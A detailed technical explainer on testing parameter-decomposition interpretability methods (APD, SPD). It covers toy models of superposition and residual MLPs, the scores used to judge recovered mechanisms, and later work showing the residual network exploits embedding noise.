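Those two pieces still sum to W, and two is fewer than five. The column split is better only because an input needs fewer of its parts. At p = 0.05, where p is the probability that a feature is active, an input needs 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 columns on average. A two-part split may need both parts whenever any feature is active:

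2 × (1 − 0.95⁵) = 0.45 parts per input

Some two-part splits need fewer parts on average. If the two parts write along columns 1 and 2, feature 1 needs only the first part, feature 2 needs only the second, and the other three features need both. The average falls to 0.37, still well above 0.25.

However, this comparison depends on how often the features are active. With W fixed, the column split needs 5p parts per input on average, and the two-part split needs up to 2 × (1 − (1 − p)⁵). These are equal at p ≈ 0.355. For the two-part split that needs fewer parts, the column split loses its advantage at p ≈ 0.31. When every feature is always active, the column split needs five parts per input and the two-part split needs two.

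For TMS 40-10, the same calculation gives an average of two columns per input, compared with up to 8.7 parts for a ten-part split. Above about p = 0.25, the ten-part split has the lower average.

These reversals are hypothetical, because a network trained on such common features would probably learn a different W. But they mean that the expected answer depends on how often the features are active as well as on the ten weights. A tester who decomposed a trained pentagon using much denser inputs could get a different answer even if the method worked correctly.

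The counts also assume that the network needs a column whenever its feature is active, which is slightly too strict. In the idealized pentagon, a feature with a value below 0.31 produces no output, so the network doesn't need its column. Excluding these cases lowers the average number of columns needed per input from 0.25 to about 0.17. Braun and colleagues' quota for APD on this network was 0.211 components per input, also below 0.25, although they don't say how they arrived at it.

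### Two scores for the match

To compare the parts with the columns of W, Braun and colleagues used two scores. The first is the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), which Conjecture's researchers had used in their 2022 autoencoder experiments. For each column of W, one looks through all the parts for the one whose corresponding column points in the most similar direction. The score is the average of these best cosines:

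MMCS = (1/m) × Σ_j max_c cos(P_c,j, W_j)

where m is the number of features, W_j is column j of W and P_c,j is column j of part c. A score of 1 means that every column of W has a match pointing in exactly the same direction.

The cosine ignores length, so a second score, the mean L2 ratio (ML2R), compares the lengths of the matched columns:

ML2R = (1/m) × Σ_j ‖P_c(j),j‖ / ‖W_j‖

Here c(j) is the part that gave the best cosine for column j, and the double bars denote Euclidean length. If a column of W is (1, 0) and its match is (0.9, 0), the cosine is 1 and the length ratio is 0.9.

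| Network | APD, MMCS | APD, ML2R | SPD, MMCS | SPD, ML2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMS 5-2 | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| TMS 40-10 | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Both methods found the right directions. Even APD's 0.996 corresponds to a typical angle of about five degrees. The methods differ more in length and in how much work these results took.

APD was very brittle on TMS 5-2. Braun and colleagues got it to work only after calculating the attribution scores on APD's own model instead of the target model, a change that didn't help on other networks. They thought interference was the likely cause, and it is severe in two dimensions. When the five columns form a regular pentagon, the root-mean-square cosine between different columns is 0.61. With 40 columns in ten dimensions it can be as low as 0.28, so the larger network may be easier to decompose.

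Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD needed less tuning than APD and gave the same result from different random starts. On TMS 5-2 they allowed it 20 subcomponents. Five matched the five columns, and the other 15 had almost no weight. For TMS 40-10, Goodfire's *SPD paper report*, which collects the runs behind the paper, lists a run that allowed 200 subcomponents, five times the number of columns.

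### Why APD's parts were too short

On TMS 5-2, the APD component that matched each column had, on average, only 89% of that column's length. The components still summed to W, so the missing 11% must have been in other components.

The shortfall in length affects the output more than the score reflects, because the network uses W twice. A component at 89% of its proper length, acting alone, gives its feature only about 80% of the proper reading. In the idealized pentagon, a feature active at 1 would then have an output of 0.49 instead of 0.69.

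The likely cause is APD's simplicity loss, which shrinks weights as well as reducing rank. Braun and colleagues suspected that this pressure competed with the minimality loss. The target model's output contains interference, so training also pushed each component to include small amounts of other features' columns. This explanation is speculative, and they did not test it separately.

SPD has no such pressure on its weights, and its length ratio of 0.993 on TMS 5-2 fits the first part of the explanation. But SPD also differs in many other ways, including how it chooses which parts to keep, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simplicity loss.

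On TMS 40-10, SPD's ratio is slightly above 1. If a subcomponent is longer than its column, either small opposite weights in other subcomponents offset the excess, or the subcomponents add up to slightly the wrong weights. An excess of 1% is too small to matter here.

### Adding a matrix that does nothing

Bushnaq and colleagues made the test harder by inserting an identity matrix, I, between the two uses of W:

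x̂ = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b)

Adding an identity matrix doesn't change the function the network computes, because it returns any vector unchanged. But the method now has another matrix to decompose, with a different kind of expected answer. In TMS 5-2 the hidden vector has two dimensions, and the identity matrix must pass both through whichever feature is active, so the expected answer is one mechanism of rank two.

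SPD should therefore return five subcomponents for W and two for I. In the version with 40 features, it should return 40 for W and ten for I. APD should return the identity as a single component.

The two subcomponents of I have no individual meaning. One could copy the first hidden dimension and the other the second. But the matrices

[1 1; 0 0] and [0 −1; 0 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows, also have rank one and also sum to the identity. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that there is no reason to expect the same pieces from different random starts, since only their sum matters. MMCS is therefore no use for this matrix. The tester has to count the subcomponents that aren't negligible, check that they sum to I, and check that they are important together.

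### The identity as a test of feature splitting

The identity matrix is also a good test for feature splitting, in which sparse autoencoders keep returning narrower units as they are made larger, even for a single linear map.

Parameter decomposition shouldn't do this, and the pentagon shows why. Suppose a method splits the identity into five rank-one pieces, each of which reads and writes along one column of W. At full strength, piece 1 alone would pass on feature 1 perfectly. But the five full-strength pieces sum to 2.5 times the identity, which the faithfulness loss rules out.

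Scaling each piece down to 40% makes the sum correct, but piece 1 then passes on only 40% of feature 1, and the other four have to supply the rest. Every input with one active feature therefore needs all five pieces, whereas with the expected answer it needs at most two.

The method could also get around this by keeping the five pieces at full strength and adding a leftover equal to −1.5 times the identity, which it marks as unneeded on every input. The sum is then correct, and each feature appears to need just one piece. Braun and colleagues relied on the sum when they first argued that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting, but the sum doesn't exclude this case.

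The masks do exclude it. With feature 1 active at 1, one permitted combination keeps the leftover in full and removes the other four pieces. The hidden vector then changes from column 1 to −0.5 times column 1, and the output for feature 1 drops to zero. In their paper on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues give this as the main reason splitting gives no advantage.

SPD passed the test. With 20 subcomponents available for each matrix of TMS 5-2 with identity, it used five for W and two for I. In the version with 40 features, it used ten for I. The MMCS for W was 1.000 in both networks, and the length ratios were 0.992 and 1.031. Vigouroux and Sharkey later found the same structure in the smaller network when they decomposed it on the full data, with one subcomponent per feature in W, another per feature in Wᵀ, and two for the identity that were always active.

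One network with a two-dimensional identity would be weak evidence about feature splitting in general. But Bushnaq and colleagues write in the VPD paper that they have seen the same behavior, with additional subcomponents going unused, in every model they decomposed with SPD or VPD, including several toy models.

APD failed to find the expected parts when there was an identity matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the new models as unmanageably difficult for APD but don't diagnose the failure. The quota may have contributed, because it would have had to cover the identity on every input with an active feature, plus one more component for each active feature.

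Bushnaq and colleagues suggest also inserting an identity map into a language model before decomposing it. Testers would then know at least one of the model's mechanisms for certain, and could adjust the method's settings until it returned the identity as a single mechanism of high rank.

### Wrong answers with perfect scores

MMCS and ML2R measure only whether each column of W has a good match among the parts, not what else the matching part contains. If APD returned the whole of W as a single component, every column would match itself exactly and both scores would be 1.000. The figures that Braun and colleagues publish show that this didn't happen, but the scores alone would not rule it out.

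Rank-one subcomponents limit the problem. All the columns of a rank-one matrix lie along the same line, so no subcomponent can match two columns that point to different corners of a pentagon. A subcomponent can still match two columns that point in exactly opposite directions, by reading the difference between the two features. Elhage and colleagues' network formed such pairs at 80% sparsity.

SPD's importance penalty would even slightly favor merging such a pair. At p = 0.05, two separate subcomponents have an average total importance of 0.1 per input. The merged one averages 0.0975, because it counts only once when both features are active. Both scores would stay at 1.000 after the merger.

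VPD's frequency penalty discourages this kind of merger. TMS 5-2 couldn't have revealed it, because its columns form a regular pentagon and no two are opposite. TMS 40-10 could contain nearly opposite columns, so it would be worth checking whether any of its subcomponents reads two features at once.

Superfluous subcomponents don't affect the scores either. The maximum in MMCS keeps only the best match, so ten further subcomponents could have large weights that cancel each other out. Testers need to check the sizes of all the subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues rank them by size and show that the sixth is already negligible.

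The scores also don't measure the causal importances, which could be 1 for every column on every input. Goodfire's report therefore includes plots of the importances when one feature is active at 0.75 and the rest are 0, and counts of how often each subcomponent has an importance above 0. The plots are easy to read, but because only one feature is active at a time, they leave out collisions between features, where the expected importances are least certain.

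The scores also don't measure interference. In the idealized pentagon, WᵀW connects each feature to its own output with a strength of 1, to its neighbors' outputs with 0.31 and to the other two with −0.81. Only the first connection helps rebuild the input. A perfect split into columns reproduces all of them, so the useful connection must be separated from the rest using the importances.

Size alone can't separate the intended connections from the interference. Shi and colleagues describe cases, in a language model and in a toy model, where the two overlap in size, so no threshold separates them. They add that nobody has tested whether parameter decomposition can separate the two when the interference is known in advance. The toy model of superposition would be a natural place to try, since its task is to copy each feature to its own output and every other connection is interference.

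Finally, the network has no nonlinear function between its two uses of W, so it stores and recovers features without computing anything new from them. Adding a hidden ReLU layer to the copying task doesn't help much. When Elhage and colleagues tried this, training raised the hidden biases until the neurons stayed in the range where a ReLU is linear. To make a network use the ReLU's nonlinearity, they had to give it a task that requires a nonlinear function, and they chose the absolute value.

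## Residual networks: testing parts that share neurons and span layers

Braun and colleagues trained small residual MLPs to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 features, to test decomposition on networks that must compute a nonlinear function. The networks have only 50 neurons, too few for each ReLU to have its own, so the parts a method should find may have to share neurons.

### The network and its task

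Each feature is active with probability 0.01, and active features take values drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. About 37% of inputs therefore have no active feature, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more.

The one-layer network computes

ŷ = W_U (W_E x + W_out ReLU(W_in W_E x))

The embedding matrix W_E assigns each feature a random unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The input matrix W_in maps the stream to 50 numbers, one per neuron. The neurons apply the ReLU, and the output matrix W_out writes the results back into the stream. W_U, the transpose of W_E, then measures how much of the stream lies along each feature's vector.

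The residual stream carries the input x forward, so the neurons only have to add ReLU(x) to produce the target, x + ReLU(x). The target is 1 for a feature value of 0.5 and −0.5 for a feature value of −0.5.

A simple solution would give 50 features one neuron each and ignore the other 50. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that an ignored feature has an average squared error of 0.167 when active, which averages to 0.083 over all 100 features. Braun and colleagues' trained network had a lower loss than this solution, but Bhagat and colleagues attribute this to noise in the residual stream rather than computation in superposition.

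The trained network treats all 100 features about equally, and its output for each is too small. When Braun and colleagues set one feature to 1, the output for that feature was about 1.6 instead of 2. They think the squared-error loss is responsible, because larger output weights would correct this error but raise the loss overall.

In the residual network, unlike in the toy model of superposition, the ReLU sits between the two matrices that the method has to decompose, so one neuron can sum contributions from several features before the ReLU is applied. The residual stream also makes the network more like a language model.

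### Why the embedding is fixed, random and wide

Braun and colleagues did not train the embedding, which simplified training and made it easier to calculate the loss of the one-neuron-per-feature solution. A commenter on the SPD paper's LessWrong page objected that real networks can learn how their features interfere in the residual stream, while in this one the overlaps are fixed by the random embedding directions.

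The random directions prevent a method from separating the features just by cutting W_in into columns. That would work if each feature had its own coordinate in the stream, because its weights would then be one column. With random directions, each of the 1,000 columns contains a little of every feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, call this the more realistic and more challenging setting for parameter decomposition. The embedding does not necessarily change what the network learns. In their version of the network, which has no residual connection and uses a different loss, training reached the same solution with and without it.

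The stream's width keeps interference low. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in magnitude, so a feature active at 1 shifts each of the other 99 outputs by about 0.03, even before the neurons have any effect. The squared errors over those outputs add up to 0.033 for an average active feature, compared with 0.083 for the solution that ignores half the features. In a stream with 100 dimensions, they would add up to 0.33. Braun and colleagues found that narrower streams gave more interference and worse performance, and they chose a wide one so that most of the remaining noise would come from the neurons.

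### One part per feature, many neurons per part

When only feature i is active, the stream contains its embedding direction e_i, multiplied by the feature's value. The product W_in e_i is a list of 50 numbers that give how strongly the feature drives each neuron. The expected part for feature i produces this list when the feature is active and nothing when it isn't:

part i = (W_in e_i) d_iᵀ

The reading direction d_i must have a dot product of 1 with e_i and 0 with every other feature's direction. Such a d_i exists for every feature because 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. To cancel the overlaps, d_i only has to be about 5% longer than e_i. In a stream with 100 dimensions, it would typically have to be more than ten times as long as e_i.

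Each part has rank one but can write to all 50 neurons. Splitting W_in by neuron would also give rank-one parts, 50 in total, but an input with a single active feature would then need the part for every neuron that feature uses. A singular value decomposition gives at most 50 parts, and an input with any active feature may need all of them. Because some inputs have no active features, the average is up to 32 parts per input, compared with one for the split by feature.

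*Making sense of parameter-space decomposition*, an introductory essay on SPD, gives two reasons why a part may be unnecessary on some input: its reading direction is absent from the matrix's input, or something later in the network erases its effect. The first reason is enough for W_in. The part for an inactive feature reads exactly 0, so any combination of such parts can be removed without changing the output, even when several other features are active. Collisions therefore don't set a minimum reconstruction loss for the expected answer here, as they do in the toy model of superposition.

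This also makes the test easier than it looks. The same LessWrong commenter argued that SPD had merely read off 100 independent directions from a space large enough to hold them. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that random directions do overlap and that 50 neurons cannot keep 100 features apart. But they agreed that overlaps this small are unlikely to matter much for reading. On the separate question of computation in superposition, they conceded that the network is a weaker test bed than they had hoped.

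The two sides were partly talking about different sets of directions in the matrix. The reading directions barely overlap, but the 100 writing directions have to fit into 50 dimensions, much as five columns fit into two dimensions in TMS 5-2. W_in therefore tests whether a method can find hidden reading directions and return more parts than the matrix's rank, but not whether it can separate features whose reading directions overlap heavily.

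### Scoring what each neuron contributes

To compare the parts with the target model, Braun and colleagues calculated how much each neuron contributes to each feature's output. For feature i and neuron n, the score is

contribution = (how strongly feature i drives neuron n) × (how strongly neuron n affects output i)

or, for all neurons at once,

(W_U[i,:] W_out) ⊙ (W_in W_E[:,i])

where W_U[i,:] is row i of W_U, W_E[:,i] is column i of W_E, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

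Suppose a network has two neurons, A and B. Feature 1 connects to A with a weight of 0.8 and to B with a weight of 0.5, and A and B connect to output 1 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Their scores are 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If feature 1 has a value of 1 and all other features are 0, the two neurons together add 0.68 to output 1, the sum of their scores.

The score leaves out the ReLU, so it can mislead when weights are negative. If feature 1 drove B with −0.5 and B affected the output with −0.4, the score would still be 0.20. But B would output 0 when the feature was 1, and when the feature was −1, B would lower the output by 0.2, although ReLU(x) is 0 there. This is probably rare in the trained network, since Bhagat and colleagues found mostly non-negative input weights in an equivalent version of it.

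One scores each part by using its weights in place of the full matrix, then picks the part with the largest contributions to the feature. A good part should use the same neurons as the target model, to about the same extent. Braun and colleagues did not expect a perfect match for APD, because the target's scores can include interference from other features' mechanisms that a single part would leave out.

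### APD: the right neurons, with some mixing

For each of the 100 features, APD found a component that used the same neurons as the target model, but the contributions were too small. Braun and colleagues attributed much of this shrinkage to the quota of 1.28 components per input, which led APD to spread some features over several components.

They measured the effect by allowing only one component on inputs with one active feature. A sizeable minority of features then had large errors. Training with k = 1 left fewer features with large errors but produced more components that each fully represented two features.

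The contribution scores can't reveal a component that mixes two features, because they compare it with the target model on only one feature at a time. Braun and colleagues looked for mixing with an ablation test modelled on causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation of a network by disturbing whatever should be irrelevant if the explanation is right. On each input they removed 50 components, half of the total, and compared the output with the target model's. In some runs they removed only components unrelated to the active features, and in the rest the 50 included the components responsible for those features.

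When feature 42 was active with a value of 1, removing unrelated components barely changed the output, while removing component 42 changed it a lot. Inputs drawn from the training data showed the same difference. Braun and colleagues had not decomposed the embedding, so the residual stream still carried x forward and the removals could affect only the ReLU part of the output.

However, the errors in each kind of run formed two clusters. Braun and colleagues attribute these to components that carry part of a second feature. Suppose component 7 also does some of the computation for feature 42. In runs that keep component 42, they still treat component 7 as unrelated and remove it about half the time, which increases the error. In runs that remove component 42, the error is smaller when component 7 remains.

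Apollo Research, where the team developed APD, also reported in its summary of the work, *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, that the results still mixed some mechanisms and had required a lot of tuning. It suspected that the quota was the cause. Braun and colleagues removed most of the mixing in a two-layer network by restricting each component to rank one in every layer, since a rank-one matrix can write in only one direction.

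SPD later used random removals like those in the ablation test during training. According to the SPD paper's acknowledgments, the team used an early version of the stochastic reconstruction loss only to validate results until Stefan Heimersheim, one of APD's developers, suggested training on it.

### SPD: one subcomponent per feature

Bushnaq and colleagues found that SPD split W_in into 100 subcomponents, each for a different feature. Across all 5,000 pairs of a feature and a neuron, the subcomponents' contributions closely matched the target model's. The researchers saw none of the secondary features that appeared in APD's components.

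The SPD paper also reports less shrinkage than with APD, but the two scores are not quite comparable. The APD score multiplies a component's share of W_in by its share of W_out, while the SPD score combines one subcomponent of W_in with the whole decomposed W_out. If an APD component's weights are 90% of their proper size in both matrices, its contributions are 81% of the target's, whereas an SPD subcomponent of W_in with the same shrinkage would score 90%.

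The number of subcomponents is also weaker evidence than it seems, because SPD could return at most 100 for each matrix in this run. Bushnaq and colleagues provide stronger evidence in a plot of causal importances, which shows that each subcomponent serves a single feature.

To make the plot, they run the network on 100 inputs, each with one feature at 0.75 and the rest at 0. Each row of the plot is one of these inputs, and each column is a subcomponent. To order the columns, they go through the features in turn and pick the unused subcomponent with the highest importance for each. For W_in, the plot has a diagonal of high values and almost nothing elsewhere.

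A second high value in a row would mean that the feature needs two subcomponents, and a second one in a column would mean that two features need the same subcomponent. High values on the diagonal are weak evidence alone, because this way of ordering the columns tends to put them there even when the importances are random. The stronger evidence is that the diagonal values are close to 1 and the other cells are nearly empty. The plot for W_out looks quite different, and APD and SPD give different results for that matrix.

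The plot doesn't cover negative values, where the right answer is less clear. Suppose a second feature feeds into neuron A from the earlier example with a weight of 0.6. If only the second feature is active, at −1, neuron A stays off with or without that feature's part. If feature 1 is also active, at 1, the second feature lowers A's input from 0.8 to 0.2, and the neurons add only 0.32 to output 1 instead of 0.68. The network then needs the second feature's part to give the same output.

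This situation isn't rare, because at least one other feature is active on 63% of the inputs that contain a given feature. Yet SPD's importance function receives −1 in both cases, so it assigns them the same importance. A plot at −0.75 would show which importance the function learns.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also recovered one part per feature from this network's input matrix. In their targeted run on three features, five subcomponents per matrix were enough, and the importance network learned to keep the three recovered subcomponents inactive when an input contained only other features. This run converged in about 500 steps, a fifth of the time the full decomposition took.

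### Parts spread over two and three layers

To test mechanisms that span several layers, Braun and colleagues kept the task and the 50 neurons but split the neurons into two layers of 25. The second layer reads the residual stream after the first layer has added its output.

Each feature now uses neurons in both layers. Suppose a feature has value 1 and each layer adds 0.3, for an output of 1.6. The second layer's input along the feature's direction is 1.3, because the first layer has already added 0.3. Without the first layer's part, that input would be only 1, the second layer would add about 0.23, and the output would fall to 1.23 rather than 1.3. The contribution score misses that the two parts work partly in sequence, because it calculates how strongly a feature drives a second-layer neuron from the embedding alone. It would therefore put the second layer's contribution at 0.23 instead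 of 0.3.

An APD component covers all the matrices, so one component can contain a feature's weights in both layers. Braun and colleagues allowed 200 components and found components that used the right neurons in each layer, but more of them represented two features than in the one-layer network. Removing unrelated components again had little effect.

APD's simplicity loss may make mechanisms that span layers harder to find, because it measures each matrix separately. If a feature drives 50 neurons in one layer through a weight vector of norm 1, the loss for W_in is 1. Splitting the same weights equally between two layers gives each half a norm of 0.71 and raises the total loss to 1.46, using Braun and colleagues' exponent of 0.9. They acknowledge that APD still favors mechanisms in fewer layers. SPD has a similar bias, since its importance penalty counts a mechanism once for every matrix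 it needs.

SPD represents a mechanism that spans two layers as one subcomponent in each layer's input matrix, and both subcomponents have high importance when the feature is active. Bushnaq and colleagues found this pattern for all 100 features. They also tried three layers of 17 neurons, with 102 features to keep the ratio of two features per neuron. APD had struggled with more than two layers because it was sensitive to its settings, but SPD succeeded. Its results on both deeper networks varied with the random seed, however.

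| Network | Neurons | Features | Subcomponents allowed per matrix | Subcomponents found per input matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two layers | 25 + 25 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Three layers | 17 + 17 + 17 | 102 | 500 | 102 |

The deeper networks give better evidence about the number of parts, because SPD had several times as many subcomponents as it needed. They also pack the writing directions more tightly. Each input matrix of the three-layer network writes 102 directions into 17 dimensions, or six per dimension, compared with two per dimension in the one-layer network.

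Even so, the count depends on which subcomponents one treats as inactive. Goodfire notes that many subcomponents in the three-layer run have importances slightly above 0 but little influence on the output. Counting them would overstate how many subcomponents the network uses, and Goodfire raised the threshold in later versions of its plots, for example to 0.1.

In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' contributions are consistently somewhat larger than the target model's. The one-layer and three-layer networks don't show this pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know why it occurs and suggest that the settings may have been poor. If the subcomponents still sum to the right weights, other subcomponents must offset the excess with small contributions of the opposite sign. Training may also have been too short, since the two-layer run lasted 50,000 steps and the three-layer run took about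 70,000 to converge. Nobody has reported testing this.

Bushnaq and colleagues matched subcomponents across layers by eye. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2026) automates this by grouping subcomponents whose importances rise and fall together over many inputs. On synthetic networks with known circuits, this recovered the expected groups. In the residual MLPs, the correlation between two subcomponents' importances should be near 1 if they serve the same feature and near 0 if they serve different ones, since the features are independent. Correlation doesn't work for parts that the network always needs, such as the two halves of the identity matrix in the toy model of superposition, because it is undefined if their importances stay at 1 on every input.

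## Whether the residual network does what its testers assumed

SPD split the input matrix of the residual MLP into one part per feature, as Bushnaq and colleagues had expected. They had no firm expectation for the output matrix, which APD and SPD decomposed differently. Braun and colleagues built the network to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, but Bhagat and colleagues later found that it probably doesn't do this.

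### Two answers for the output matrix

Before decomposing the output matrix, W_out, Bushnaq and colleagues thought it might contain a separate mechanism for each feature, or be a single mechanism that carries all the neurons' results back into the residual stream, like the identity matrix in the modified toy model of superposition.

APD had found about 100 parts, roughly one per feature. SPD found 50 subcomponents, although it had room for 100, and many of them were important even when only one feature was active. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that W_out is one mechanism of rank 50 and that APD had been wrong.

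SPD's developers therefore took the right answer for W_out from the method they were testing. SPD could hardly have failed on W_out, because they were prepared to accept either result. It makes more sense to treat this run as a measurement, made with a method that had already worked on W_in, and to ask what other evidence supports the result.

Their best reason is that APD's quota, the average number of components an input may use, was too low for SPD's answer. If W_out is a single component, the network needs it whenever any feature is active, in addition to one component for each active feature. W_out adds 0.63 components per input on average and the features add 1, for a total of 1.63, but Braun and colleagues had set the quota to 1.28. APD's failure to find SPD's answer is therefore only weak evidence against it, though this doesn't show that the answer is correct.

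Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that SPD's parts show less shrinkage than APD's and no trace of secondary features. These observations mostly concern the input matrix, so they are a reason to trust SPD more in general but only indirect evidence about W_out. Finally, they say the result fits a mathematical theory of computation in superposition, which was unpublished at the time. The test needed an independent theory, but readers couldn't check this one, and it applies to W_out only if the network does compute in superposition.

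The answer also depended on the strength of the importance penalty. When Bushnaq and colleagues raised it, SPD split W_out into roughly one subcomponent per feature, much as APD had. They rejected that result because the importances fell far below 1 and the reconstruction losses rose. They could also check the penalty on W_in, where they expected each feature to have its own subcomponent. The penalty that gave 50 subcomponents for W_out was the one that gave this result. This is a sensible way to calibrate the method if the same penalty suits both matrices.

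### Too few neurons for 100 output parts

Counting dimensions gives a stronger argument against APD's answer. When only feature i is active, the 50 neurons' activations form a vector. A part of W_out that serves only feature i must give a nonzero output for this vector and zero for the other 99 features' vectors. W_in can have such parts because 100 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional stream are linearly independent. But at most 50 vectors of length 50 can be linearly independent, so W_out can't have such a part for each of the 100 features.

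The parts could still separate the features approximately, but not very well. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a lower limit on the leakage when F features share d dimensions and each part reads its own feature at strength 1:

average squared leakage ≥ (F − d) / (d × (F − 1))

With 100 features and 50 neurons, this is 0.0101, so a typical wrong part picks up about 10% of the active feature's signal. The squared readings of the 99 wrong parts add up to about 1, which equals the right part's squared reading. Masking the wrong parts at random would therefore noticeably change the output.

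This is evidence against W_out splitting into 100 clean parts, but it doesn't prove that W_out is one block. W_out could also split into 50 parts, each carrying the output of one neuron. If some neurons are inactive on an input, the network would use fewer than 50 parts for that input. To choose between these two possibilities, one would have to check whether all 50 subcomponents are important on every input with an active feature, or only many of them. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the subcomponents both ways.

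A commenter on the SPD paper's LessWrong page worried about what this means for language models. The output matrix of every MLP layer in a transformer has a direct linear path to the model's output, so SPD might return each matrix whole and reveal nothing about it. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that networks computing in superposition probably do use the output matrix as one global linear map, because reading out each result separately adds a lot of noise. One of them had assumed the opposite in an earlier theoretical construction, until another researcher corrected it. They would want SPD to show a single global map if that is what the network uses.

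More fundamentally, the weights of different mechanisms may not add together at all. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) imagine a network that must multiply each of two features by 2. The network stores both in one dimension, one as positive values and the other as negative values, so a single weight of 2 does both jobs. Two separate mechanisms would each need a weight of 2, for a sum of 4. The shared weight could be called a single component, but Olah and colleagues think this becomes less natural when features share their weights only partly. They suspect that shared weights sometimes behave more like the maximum of the separate weights than their sum, and they name APD as a method that assumes a sum.

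Bushnaq and colleagues disagree in the LessWrong discussion. They hold that superposition allows more features than dimensions but never more circuits than weights, and say they have been unable to construct a general theory in which the circuits' weights don't sum to the network's weights. Nobody has settled this for trained networks. If Olah and colleagues are right, some networks have no decomposition of the kind these methods are designed to find.

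### Noise in the target

Bhagat and colleagues first posted their analysis in June 2025. They started by rewriting the residual network as a simpler one. The embedding W_E has 1,000 rows and 100 columns, and the network's output is

output = W_EᵀW_E x + A ReLU(Bx)

where B = W_in W_E connects the 100 features to the neurons, and A = W_EᵀW_out connects the neurons to the 100 outputs. Training compares this output with x + ReLU(x), so the error is

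target − output = (ReLU(x) + Mx) − A ReLU(Bx), with M = I − W_EᵀW_E

This is exactly the error of a plain layer of 50 neurons, with no residual stream, that has to learn ReLU(x) + Mx. (The main text of the paper writes the factors of M in the opposite order, but then the dimensions don't match.)

M is zero on the diagonal because every embedding direction has length 1. Its other entries are minus the dot products between different directions, so they are typically about 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03 in size. They represent the interference between features in the stream, which the neurons have to cancel in addition to the task Braun and colleagues intended.

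Bhagat and colleagues compare the network's loss with 0.083, the loss of the naive solution that gives 50 features one neuron each and ignores the rest. This figure applies to a noise-free target. If the naive solution also left the noise uncorrected, its loss would rise by 0.033 to about 0.116. The trained network's loss is about 0.06.

Bhagat and colleagues found that the network does well only with the noise, even though one would expect a second task to make its job harder. When they set M to zero and trained on sparse inputs, the loss was no better than 0.083. When they replaced M with random numbers, the loss fell below 0.083 again, and a random symmetric matrix reproduced the original results almost exactly.

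They then varied the size of the random entries from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell as the noise increased to about 0.03, then rose again. Braun and colleagues had made the stream 1,000 dimensions wide to keep noise low, but that width happened to produce close to the amount of noise that minimized the loss.

It was still possible that noise only helped training find a good solution that would also work without noise. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with noise and continued training it on the noise-free target. Its loss immediately returned to the naive level.

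### Why noise lowers the loss

Without noise, sharing neurons between features can match the naive solution, but no arrangement of 50 neurons can beat it, at least on inputs with one active feature. For each feature, we can list the 100 outputs that the neurons produce when that feature alone is active at 1. These lists form the columns of a 100 × 100 matrix, which should equal the identity. With only 50 neurons, the matrix has rank at most 50, so its total squared error from the identity is at least 50, or 0.5 per feature. An active feature is positive half the time, and its square then averages 1/3, so the loss is at least 0.5 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.083.

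With noise, the neurons have to approximate I + M for positive inputs instead of I. The identity scales every direction equally, so neglecting any 50 directions adds the same loss. I + M scales directions by factors from about 0.3 to about 1.5, so the network can use its 50 neurons for the directions with large factors and neglect the others with little added loss. For an embedding of this size, the minimum loss for positive inputs falls from 0.083 to about 0.048. If the neurons are inactive on negative inputs, the uncorrected noise there adds about 0.016, which brings the total to 0.064, close to the trained network's loss.

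The trained weights fit this explanation. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons' reading and writing directions lie mostly in the 50-dimensional space that M stretches in the positive direction. Without the ReLU, the two weight matrices together preserve about 50 directions and strongly weaken the rest, with a sharp drop between the two groups. The input weights are mostly non-negative, so the neurons should be nearly inactive on negative inputs.

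To test how much M determines, Bhagat and colleagues also built weights from M alone, without training, using a factorization that keeps the input weights non-negative. These weights beat the naive loss for a range of noise levels, but they had a higher loss and were less sparse than the trained weights. Bhagat and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully worked out what the trained network does.

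They also found that the solution depends on how often features are active. When each feature is active with a probability of up to about 0.05, the network treats all features alike. Above about 0.2, it gives half the features a neuron each and uses positive output weights to add a roughly constant amount to the other outputs, which compensates for its lack of a bias. A tester who trained the network on denser data would therefore need to recover different mechanisms.

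### What the decomposition can still show

In SPD's defence, a decomposition can correctly describe a network's weights even if people are mistaken about what the network uses them for. This defence holds for the input matrix, because each of its 100 parts reads one feature whether the neurons then compute 100 ReLUs or cancel noise.

However, the argument would also apply to an untrained network. If W_in contained random numbers, an input with one active feature would still need only that feature's part, and the expected answer would still be 100 parts. Success on W_in therefore shows that SPD can recover the directions in which the data are sparse, but not that it has found anything the network learned.

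Decomposing an untrained copy of the network would be an easy control. Borobia and colleagues used this control for sparse autoencoders, comparing ten layers of a language model with the same layers of a randomly initialized copy. Directions learned from the trained model leaked into each other more than random directions do, while those from the untrained copy leaked about as much as random ones. The researchers could therefore attribute the extra leakage to what the model had learned. For W_in, the number of parts should be the same in both networks, so a tester would have to compare how the parts use the neurons.

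The LessWrong commenter, who objected that W_in is easy to decompose because its features barely interfere, also thought that real networks would learn to arrange their features so that interference helps them. Bushnaq and colleagues agreed that the arrangement matters but doubted that interference between circuits can be helpful in general. A 2026 note in Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal, describes a case in a real language model that supports their doubt. One connection makes the model more likely to predict "utions" after "IN". That sequence never occurs in the training data, so the connection only increases the loss. Tests on the residual MLP can't settle the dispute, because its embedding is fixed.

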